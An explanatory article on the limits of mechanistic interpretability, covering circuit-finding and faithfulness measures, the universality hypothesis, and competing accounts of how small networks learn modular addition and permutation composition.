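# Limits of mechanistic interpretability: when circuit explanations fail to generalise

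## What a circuit is and what it would mean for one to generalise

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the network does well at some task. No programmer writes the resulting algorithm, so researchers try to recover it from the weights, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They usually look for a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts and connections which, on their account, produces one particular behaviour.

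This sense of the term comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images. *Zoom In* describes a circuit as a handful of features joined by the weights between them. Each feature is a direction in the network's activity that represents one concept, such as a curve or a car wheel. Researchers who study language models mostly work with components larger than single features.

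A typical circuit comes from one trained network, one task and prompts built from a few templates. People often go on to claim that language models in general do the task this way, or that the same parts will still be at work when the prompt is reworded. Such claims may well be true, but Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no coherent theory of when a finding about one network carries over to another, and without one it is hard to say what would count as evidence.

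### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). That vector starts a running total that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in.

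Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads copy information from some token positions to others. For example, in "The Colosseum is in", a head at the last word can copy information about the Colosseum from earlier in the sentence. The MLP block consists of many small units called neurons and processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the network is to predict it as the next token.

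GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The experiments below all rely on being able to remove or replace one component's contribution and see what the later layers do with the altered sum, which is possible because each component only adds to the residual stream.

### How researchers find a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with a task, which in practice is a set of prompts and a way to score the model's answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris".

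The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activity of every part. While running the Colosseum prompt again, the researcher overwrites one part's activity with the saved Louvre value and checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every part shows which ones matter. This method is called activation patching, and which parts it can detect depends on the second prompt. With the Louvre prompt, parts that handle the landmark show an effect, but parts that detect that the text is English do not, because their activity is the same in both runs. If the second prompt is "Il Colosseo è dentro", the language parts show an effect instead.

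Ablation means switching a part off by setting its output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another input (so patching can also be a form of ablation). The choice of method can change what a researcher concludes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their values on other capital questions, the margin barely moved, because the neurons emit nearly the same signal whatever the question. The answer depends on that signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it carries information about the particular country. A researcher who used only zero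 ablation could have mistaken these neurons for a circuit specific to capital cities, even with the random-neuron control.

Patching is also slow because each connection between components needs its own experiment. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, and larger models have far more. An attribution method instead estimates each result by multiplying the difference in a part's activity between the two prompts by the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to that activity. This scores every connection with only two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. The estimate assumes this slope is constant, so it goes wrong where the slope is flat at the starting point and steep further along. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet *are*"), Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built with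 this simple version reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they contained 1,000 connections. To correct for this, they average the slope over five points between the two inputs.

The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring parts and discards the rest. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the connections that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Finally, the researcher interprets the circuit by looking at which words each remaining head attends to and what it adds to the stream, then describing the algorithm that the parts carry out together. This step is done mostly by hand. The standard scores test only the list of parts, so the description of the algorithm can be wrong even when the list is right.

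### How researchers test one

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything else, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when the researcher ablates the circuit. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real models contain such redundancy, including backup heads that do little until another head fails.

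The standard measure of sufficiency is faithfulness. In the form that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for their benchmark of circuit-finding methods, it is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score (usually the logit difference), G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every part ablated. Suppose the full model's logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4.0. With every part set to its average, the model still leans slightly towards Rome, at 1.0. The circuit alone gives 3.4. Then f = (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of what the model does beyond its default lean.

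The same formula measures necessity when applied to the model *without* the circuit. If the logit difference falls to 1.3, the score is 0.1, which is good because little of the behaviour is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) explains that a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

A faithfulness score can be too high. Suppose the circuit gives 5.5, so that f = 1.5. The circuit now favours Rome more strongly than the full model does, most likely because the researcher left out parts that push against the right answer. Those parts belong to the model's computation, so an explanation of the model has to include them. Real scores can be far above 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of garden-path sentences (ones that lead the reader into a wrong first parse),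 a circuit for one type of sentence scored 3.48 and a circuit for another type scored 0.20. Mueller and colleagues therefore offer two measures. One rewards high scores and is meant for finding only the parts that help performance. The other takes the distance from 1 in either direction and is meant for explaining the algorithm, so it is the relevant one here.

Faithfulness is also averaged over prompts, so a circuit that scores 1.5 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half can get a perfect 1. The score depends on the researcher's ablation method as well as the circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly insignificant changes in this method can change the score considerably.

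Researchers often compare two circuits by their overlap, measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Two circuits of ten heads each that share six have 14 distinct heads between them, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. A transfer test instead measures a circuit's faithfulness on inputs other than those it came from. The two measures can disagree. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital with one for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" *gems*). The circuits' overlap in components was 0.58, but the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, and the capitals circuit only 0.2 on categories. Overlap treats every part as equally important and is the same in both directions, whereas faithfulness can depend on a single connection and tends to favour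 the larger circuit. Across all the task pairs in the study, the two measures correlated strongly (0.86), but circuits with almost nothing in common can be expected not to transfer. Overlap predicted little in the middle range, where the result is harder to guess.

### Explanations that tie and explanations that fail

A perfect score does not make an explanation the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), which is small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and for each of them an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits several incompatible explanations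 equally well. Preferring the smallest circuit does not always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a case with two internal nodes, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output equal to "A or B"; the circuits {A} and {B} are equally small and equally perfect. Méloux and colleagues leave it open whether this matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control the network may be content with any explanation that works. Failure to generalise is a different trouble. None of the 85 circuits gets XOR wrong, so testing more of the same inputs would not eliminate any of them. A circuit that fails to generalise does get something wrong: it matches the model on the prompts where researchers found it and departs from the model elsewhere, and as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) stresses, agreement on a single sample is compatible with a vastly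 different function overall. More inputs can expose that. (They can sometimes break a tie as well, when two explanations agree on one set of prompts and disagree on the next.)

### Generalise to what?

The least demanding test of generalisation is whether a circuit explanation holds on new prompts for the same task. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't establish how a model behaves outside the prompts used, so how far they generalise has to be tested. Yavuz gives a small example in three models of one to two billion parameters, using two-step riddles such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their activity on the first step alone made the model begin its answer with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 riddles. The effect carried over to rephrasings of the same riddle but was much weaker on other riddles,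 so the neurons were tied to the individual riddle more than to two-step reasoning in general.

A second way to test generalisation across prompts is to repeat the whole search on new prompts and see whether it finds the same circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in different but equivalent examples can change the result substantially. That alone doesn't show that the original circuit fails on the new examples, which would require a transfer test.

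If a circuit for one task also serves a related task, that is evidence of a general mechanism. But a circuit that serves every task equally well explains little about the task it is named after, since it may be only the machinery the model needs to produce any sensible output. Researchers therefore also test for specificity by checking whether ablating the circuit hurts its own task more than it hurts others.

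Changing the seed, which sets the random starting point of a training run, gives a different network from the same training setup. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks (an older design that reads its input one step at a time) to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also studied a sentence-completion task in five models that share GPT-2 small's architecture and differ only in seed. Under a strict threshold, where a set of attention heads counted as carrying the answer only if it succeeded in more than 95% of trials, some models needed two heads and others three.

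That last difference is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't determine the circuit, because a count that depends on a cut-off can jump when the model has barely changed. At a looser threshold all five models needed two heads, and one model went from two to three and back late in training while its accuracy stayed the same. The recurrent networks are stronger evidence, though they are also much less like a language model.

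A circuit may also be claimed to generalise beyond different seeds, to another architecture or a larger model, but the components of these networks do not correspond one to one. A 24-layer model has no single counterpart to head 3 in layer 5 of a 12-layer model, and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary even between two seeds. Researchers therefore cannot transfer the circuit directly and measure its faithfulness. They have to search again in the new network and then decide whether the result is "the same circuit".

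### Five senses of "the same circuit"

Trott distinguishes five axes on which two circuits may correspond. Take a previous-token head, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one. Two networks correspond functionally if both contain such a head, wherever it is. They correspond developmentally if the head appears at a similar point in training, for instance after about two billion tokens. They correspond positionally if the head is in a similar location, either absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always about halfway up). They correspond relationally if the head interacts with other components in similar ways, for instance by passing its output to a certain kind of head in a later layer. They correspond configurationally if the head's weights occupy the same region of weight-space in both networks.

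Two circuits can match on one axis and differ on another. In Trott's test case, heads of this kind emerged at consistent times across seeds but not in consistent places. Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, and uses the others to describe how alike they are. That seems right as a minimum, but two networks can each contain a previous-token head and use it in quite different algorithms, so finding the same circuit in both does not show that they work the same way.

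### Universality, and why small models depend on it

The universality hypothesis behind much of this work is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. It is the third of three "speculative claims" in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues had seen curve-detecting neurons in four families of image classifier and suspected that the hypothesis was true, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers can build something like a periodic table of features, and each discovery applies to every network. If it is mostly false, they wrote, researchers must pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Later researchers have distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks share the same circuits, from a weak one, in which they share only general principles.

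Research on small models depends most on the universality hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers. They aimed to find simple patterns that researchers could later apply to larger models. Unless some form of universality holds, the findings of such work apply only to the small models.

Knowing when circuits generalise from one model to another would be useful even if software could find the circuits in any new model. Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, if only to make sense of all the circuits found. Searching a large model also takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know when a small one can stand in for it.

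Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing either model's algorithm. They make variants of one model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether the second model's internal activity is as similar to the variants' activity as the first model's is. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families, where 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this test. These scores suggest that a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could stand in for one with 2.8 billion, but a GPT-2 model could not. However, to know which parts to alter, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that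 other researchers had already found in these models, including the large ones.

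## Modular addition: do differently built networks learn different algorithms?

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Interpretability researchers like the task because its mathematics is fully understood and, when the modulus is small, they can check every sum. The task also gave rise to an influential argument against universality. In 2023 a group at MIT reported that two networks, which differed mainly in how their attention worked, had learned different algorithms for it. In 2025 a group led from McGill University analysed the same two networks and concluded that both had learned the same algorithm.

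### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began to get nearly all of them right. The researchers wanted to explain this delayed generalisation, known as grokking. They worked out from the trained network's weights that it adds using an algorithm now called Clock.

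The network first turns each number into an angle. It places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go once round the circle in order. If k is 14, each number sits 14/113 of a turn beyond the last. The network then adds the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

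sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

This gives a new point on the circle, at the angle w(a+b). The network doesn't need a separate step for sums past 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the logit cos(w(a+b−c)), which is at its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single circle leaves some wrong answers nearly tied with the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the correct answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their cosines.

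Adding the angles is the difficult step, because every term in it multiplies a function of a by a function of b. A neuron in an MLP block can't multiply its inputs directly, since it only sums them with weights and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative (a function called ReLU). An attention head can multiply, because it scales the information it copies by an attention weight, and both the information and the weight can depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads computed such products, while the other two only enlarged the circles.

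The five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and the network's loss on unseen pairs fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced its logits with the fitted formula. Ablating any one of the five frequencies in the logits worsened the network's performance, while ablating everything else cut the loss by 70%. Four more networks trained from different seeds also added angles, but they used different frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. The algorithm therefore looked universal across seeds, and researchers soon tried to extend it to permutations and later looked for it in language models.

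### The Pizza

The Clock algorithm needs attention to multiply. To find out what a network does when attention can't multiply, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add mod 59. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A had constant attention weights, so each head just added together what it read from the two numbers. Model A still learned the task, and like Model B it placed the numbers on circles.

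Zhong and colleagues proposed that Model A averages the two points, which takes only addition. The midpoint of a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the second bracket is a direction, and it depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and each sum has a line of its own. (The lines cut the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza.) The factor in front sets how far from the centre the midpoint lies, and it depends on the difference between the two numbers. The MLP block then has to double the angle, from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons together make an absolute value. The two algorithms end with these logits:

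Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

On a clock face, with w = 30°, the extra factor is a weakness. For 10 + 3 the two points are at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint lies in the direction 15°, about 0.26 of the way from the centre to the rim. For 0 + 1 the midpoint lies in the same direction but 0.97 of the way out. Both midpoints are on the line for the answer 1, so Pizza gets both sums right, but its signal for 10 + 3 is about a quarter as strong. The points for 1 + 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, the factor is 0 and every answer gets the same logit. The same happens for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, although the three sums have different answers. Clock would give the right answer a score of 1 in all of these cases.

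With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many pairs come close. Using several circles remedies this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left Model A with one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three it got 91.4%, while Model B needed only three to get 100%.

The first test to tell the two algorithms apart compared both formulas with Model A's logits, computed with only one circle kept. On each of three circles, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%.

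They also devised two measures that work on any network. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the logits respond to a small move of a's point and a small move of b's. The responses are identical if the network uses only the sum of the two points, but can differ if it multiplies them, because the effect of moving one point then depends on where the other is. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b to how much it varies across all pairs. A low score means that the difference largely determines the logit, as Pizza predicts. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

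Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention scored as Pizza and those with a lot scored as Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to score as Clock. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because attention weights remain single numbers. Consistent with this, a network 1,024 units wide learned Pizza even with full attention, although they needed several tries to get one.

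This division into two algorithms leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them on lines or looping curves. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces curves like these, so some of the networks may have combined the same components differently, but Zhong and colleagues left that question for later work.

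### How an MLP block doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that Model A's MLP block doubles the angle largely by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explain how a block of ReLU neurons manages it, again in networks with constant attention and modulus 59. Each neuron reads the midpoint along a direction of its own, given by an angle φ, and writes to the logits at the angle 2φ. If a network had infinitely many neurons, with their angles spread evenly round the circle, their total would be an integral:

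∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. A real network has 512 neurons. On this account each one supplies a thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve, as in a first calculus course. In the main network the approximation was off by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more, and in 100 of the 151 all the neurons read and wrote at matching frequencies, which the account requires.

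They also found something awkward for the picture of two algorithms. A network with constant attention ought to be a Pizza, but when they fitted both formulas to its full logits, Clock explained 98% of the variance and Pizza 86%. The reason is that most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It adds to the logits a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are opposite each other, the first part equals +1, so this term is strongest where Pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues had found the same expression in Model A and called it an accompanying pizza, but it hardly affected that model's final predictions. They calculated their 99% figure after removing all but one circle from the logits, which also removes this term.

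If the second wave has 0.42 times the weight of the first, the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, compared with 0 to 1 in plain Pizza. If the factor were constant, the formula would be Clock's. A network that cannot multiply in its attention can therefore still produce logits that look like Clock's. This makes Nanda and colleagues' 95% fit weaker evidence for Clock in particular, although they had also found products inside two of the heads.

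### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. These sets of evenly spaced candidates are called cosets, and only 10 is in both.

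A neuron can pick out a coset if its frequency divides the modulus. Mod 66, for instance, a neuron at frequency 11 responds identically to any two numbers that have the same remainder on division by 6. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such frequencies, but a neuron can still pick out an approximate coset, as McCracken and colleagues call it. Frequency 17 places each number n at position 17n mod 59 on a circle. Since 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59, 7 is next to 0 on this circle, and 14 is next to 7. A neuron that responds most to 0 therefore also responds strongly to 7 and 52, and a little less to 14 and 45. Each frequency gives an approximate coset of candidate answers, and only the right answer is near the middle of all of them.

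If this is how networks add, a larger modulus should need more frequencies, but not many more. McCracken and colleagues consider a network that adds up m equally strong waves at random frequencies, with modulus n. They prove that with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 50% chance of a lead of 0.1m, this requires four frequencies when n is 59 and eight when n is a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in the trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve over a wide range of moduli.

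McCracken and colleagues also report that the input to nearly all first-layer neurons is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. Nanda and colleagues had fitted most neurons with products, but they fitted the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. ReLU turns a sum of waves into something that contains products, so both fits can be right.

The abstract algorithm is weak because it is easy to satisfy. McCracken and colleagues note that any neuron computing a sinusoid will activate on approximate cosets, so Clock and Pizza would both qualify even if the two networks differed exactly as Zhong and colleagues described. McCracken and colleagues accept this when they compare the two to programs that perform the same search with different data structures. They do not refute the lower-level difference, and they place universality one level above it.

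### The same disc in both networks

In a second paper from the same group, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues deny that there is a lower-level difference. They note that the split between Clock and Pizza had suggested that circuits in larger models might be far harder to identify than expected.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, they grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, recorded one group's pre-ReLU values on all 3,481 input pairs, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Under Clock, the pairs should form a ring, because all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point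 of the rim, whereas under Pizza they should fill a disc. Both networks produced a disc, and two components explained more than 99% of the variance in each. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly to pairs whose two numbers lie close together on the circle, a dependence on distance that was supposed to be distinctive of Pizza.

Their theorem explains where the disc comes from. It assumes that every neuron at a given frequency takes in cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where the shifts φ and φ′ can differ from neuron to neuron. If φ equals φ′ within each neuron, the input becomes

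(cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

The two brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points. That sum is all the neurons receive about a and b, however many neurons there are, so as a group they trace out Pizza's disc. If the two shifts vary independently, the neurons together keep both points in full. The result has four coordinates and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. Clock's ring cannot arise in either case, because it needs products and the theorem assumes there are none. The argument against Clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption.

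To check this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. MLP-Add has no attention and feeds the sum of the two embeddings to an MLP, while MLP-Concat feeds them in side by side. For each design, they recorded which input pairs (a, b) the neurons responded to most. In both transformers these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if the shifts are equal. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two transformers' distributions were less than 0.04 apart, whereas those of MLP-Add and MLP-Concat were 0.29 apart.

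MLP-Concat is the exception, because it learns the torus. Four components each explain about a quarter of the variance, and the neurons respond about equally to all pairs, so opposite numbers cause no trouble. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as a case of universality because the disc is a projection of the torus. That seems generous, since the projection loses the information that would separate 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 on a clock face. A network that learns the disc needs other frequencies to tell them apart.

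Ordinary attention does also seem to add something. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found product terms in some first-layer neurons of those transformers, and describe attention as a weak non-linearity. In their own networks, the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, which their table labels a very strong difference, but only 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. They trained these networks with different settings from the originals, and the settings also differed between the two kinds of attention. The reanalysis of old networks covered one Pizza and one Clock, both mod 59, so it did not include the mod 113 network in which Nanda and colleagues had found heads that multiply.

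*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that products also arise before the non-linear step of an MLP block in a quite different architecture, a model that receives pictures of a and b and generates a picture of the answer. This is weak evidence about small transformers, but it counts against the claim that networks never learn Clock's multiplication.

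### What still varies, and what the dispute was about

Even if networks all learn the same algorithm, they differ in which frequencies they use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the random seed. It shows that in two-layer networks, several frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and the one that starts strongest and best aligned grows fastest until it dominates. The number of frequencies also depends on the network's design. McCracken and colleagues found that an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every possible frequency, about half the modulus. Adding a trainable embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful, but they do not know why.

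The disagreement over Clock and Pizza was partly about the networks themselves and partly about definitions. In the Clock account, Model B's attention adds the angles before the MLP block does anything, and a disc at that point is strong evidence against this. In an appendix, however, Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in the output rather than by the circuit that computes it. By that definition the two original networks do differ. Distance irrelevance describes their outputs, and finding a disc in the first layer does not change the scores of 0.17 and 0.85.

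McCracken and colleagues add that earlier work used "algorithm" to mean the computation on a single circle, while they use it to mean the strategy of the whole network. Which meaning is more useful depends on what one wants to predict. The whole-network description predicts roughly how many frequencies a larger modulus will require, but not how a damaged network will fail. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, whereas Model B's did not depend on a − b.

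Model B most likely succeeds on pairs of nearly opposite numbers, where Model A fails, because of the product terms from its attention. It cannot be using a second circle, as the networks of Yip and colleagues do, because the experiment had removed all but one. The product terms may account for less than 1% of the variance in the first layer and still determine the answer for these pairs, since the disc gives almost no signal there. One could test this by deleting the product terms from Model B and checking whether it then fails on the same pairs as Model A.

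## Permutation groups: three explanations of the same small networks

Networks trained on modular addition use different frequencies from seed to seed. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked how far this variation extends across a larger family of tasks, with permutations of five items as their main case. Two other teams later trained the same kind of network on the same task, and each of the three teams described a different algorithm.

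### The task and the parity circuit

Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output their composition xy, the permutation that has the same effect as doing y and then x. The order matters because swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the swaps the other way round. The 120 permutations form a group under composition, called S5. The numbers mod 113 form a group under addition, so modular addition belongs to the same family of tasks.

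The network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, applies ReLU, and passes the result to each of the 120 logits with a separate weight.

Part of the answer is easy to get. Every permutation is a series of swaps, and the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, however one chooses them. Write s(x) = 1 if x is even and −1 if it is odd. Then s(xy) = s(x)·s(y), so if x is even and y is odd, xy must be odd, which leaves 60 candidates. Two neurons can work this out:

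ReLU(s(x) − s(y)) and ReLU(s(y) − s(x))

If x is even and y is odd, the first neuron gives 2 and the other gives 0. If the parities match, both give 0. The network then gives each candidate z the logit s(z)·(1 − t), where t is the two neurons' total. For an even x and an odd y, t is 2, so the 60 odd candidates get +1 and the 60 even ones get −1. All three groups of researchers agree that networks learn a circuit like this, but they disagree about how a network chooses among the 60 candidates with the right parity.

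### Multiplying matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Parity is the simplest useful example and uses 1×1 matrices. A larger example uses 5×5 matrices that shuffle the five coordinates of a vector. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, so one dimension carries no information. Removing it leaves 4×4 matrices, called the standard representation. Besides a trivial one, S5 has six representations that do not split into smaller ones. In modular addition, the corresponding representations are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency.

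Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them to get the matrix for xy, and multiplies that by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate z. The logit for z is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the final product. If z is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of items that xy and z send to the same place, minus one, so the correct answer scores 4 and an answer that is off by one swap scores 2. With rotation matrices, the same procedure is the Clock algorithm.

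In their main network, the parity and standard traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with just these two terms cut the loss by 70%. The tables that encode x and y held 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, sixteen for the entries of the 4×4 matrices and one for parity. When the researchers ablated the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix for xy, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing uniformly among the 120 answers.

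The evidence for the middle step, matrix multiplication, was weaker. The entries of the matrix for xy explained only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation. Parity, where the matrices are single numbers, was the only case in which Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons do the multiplication.

### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues used these networks to test two versions of the universality hypothesis. In the strong version, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak version, the models follow the same principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

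They trained this network and a transformer on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found signs of their algorithm in every case. But when they trained 50 networks, differing only in seed, on S5, the networks varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Most learned two, usually parity and standard, while some learned more. Parity generally came first, but the others did not follow in order of size. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, although they had more parameters.

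The choice wasn't purely random either. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer low-dimensional representations. Multiplying each standard matrix by the permutation's parity gives another four-dimensional representation, so by that reasoning the two should be about equally common. Networks learned the second one much less often, even though it performs better for a given size of weights.

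They therefore accepted weak universality and rejected the strong form. Researchers can list in advance the representations a network might use, but they must examine each network to learn which ones it does use. The case for weak universality, however, assumes that all these networks multiply matrices.

### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the setup and trained 128 networks on S5. Apart from parity, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication. They noticed that the input to most neurons took only a few distinct values.

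To see where these values come from, take the 24 permutations that leave item 1 in place 1. They form a subgroup, meaning that composing any two of them gives another of the 24. Another 24 permutations send item 1 to place 2, another 24 send it to place 3, and so on. Each of these five sets is a coset of the subgroup, and together they cover all 120 permutations. (The even and the odd permutations are likewise two cosets of 60.)

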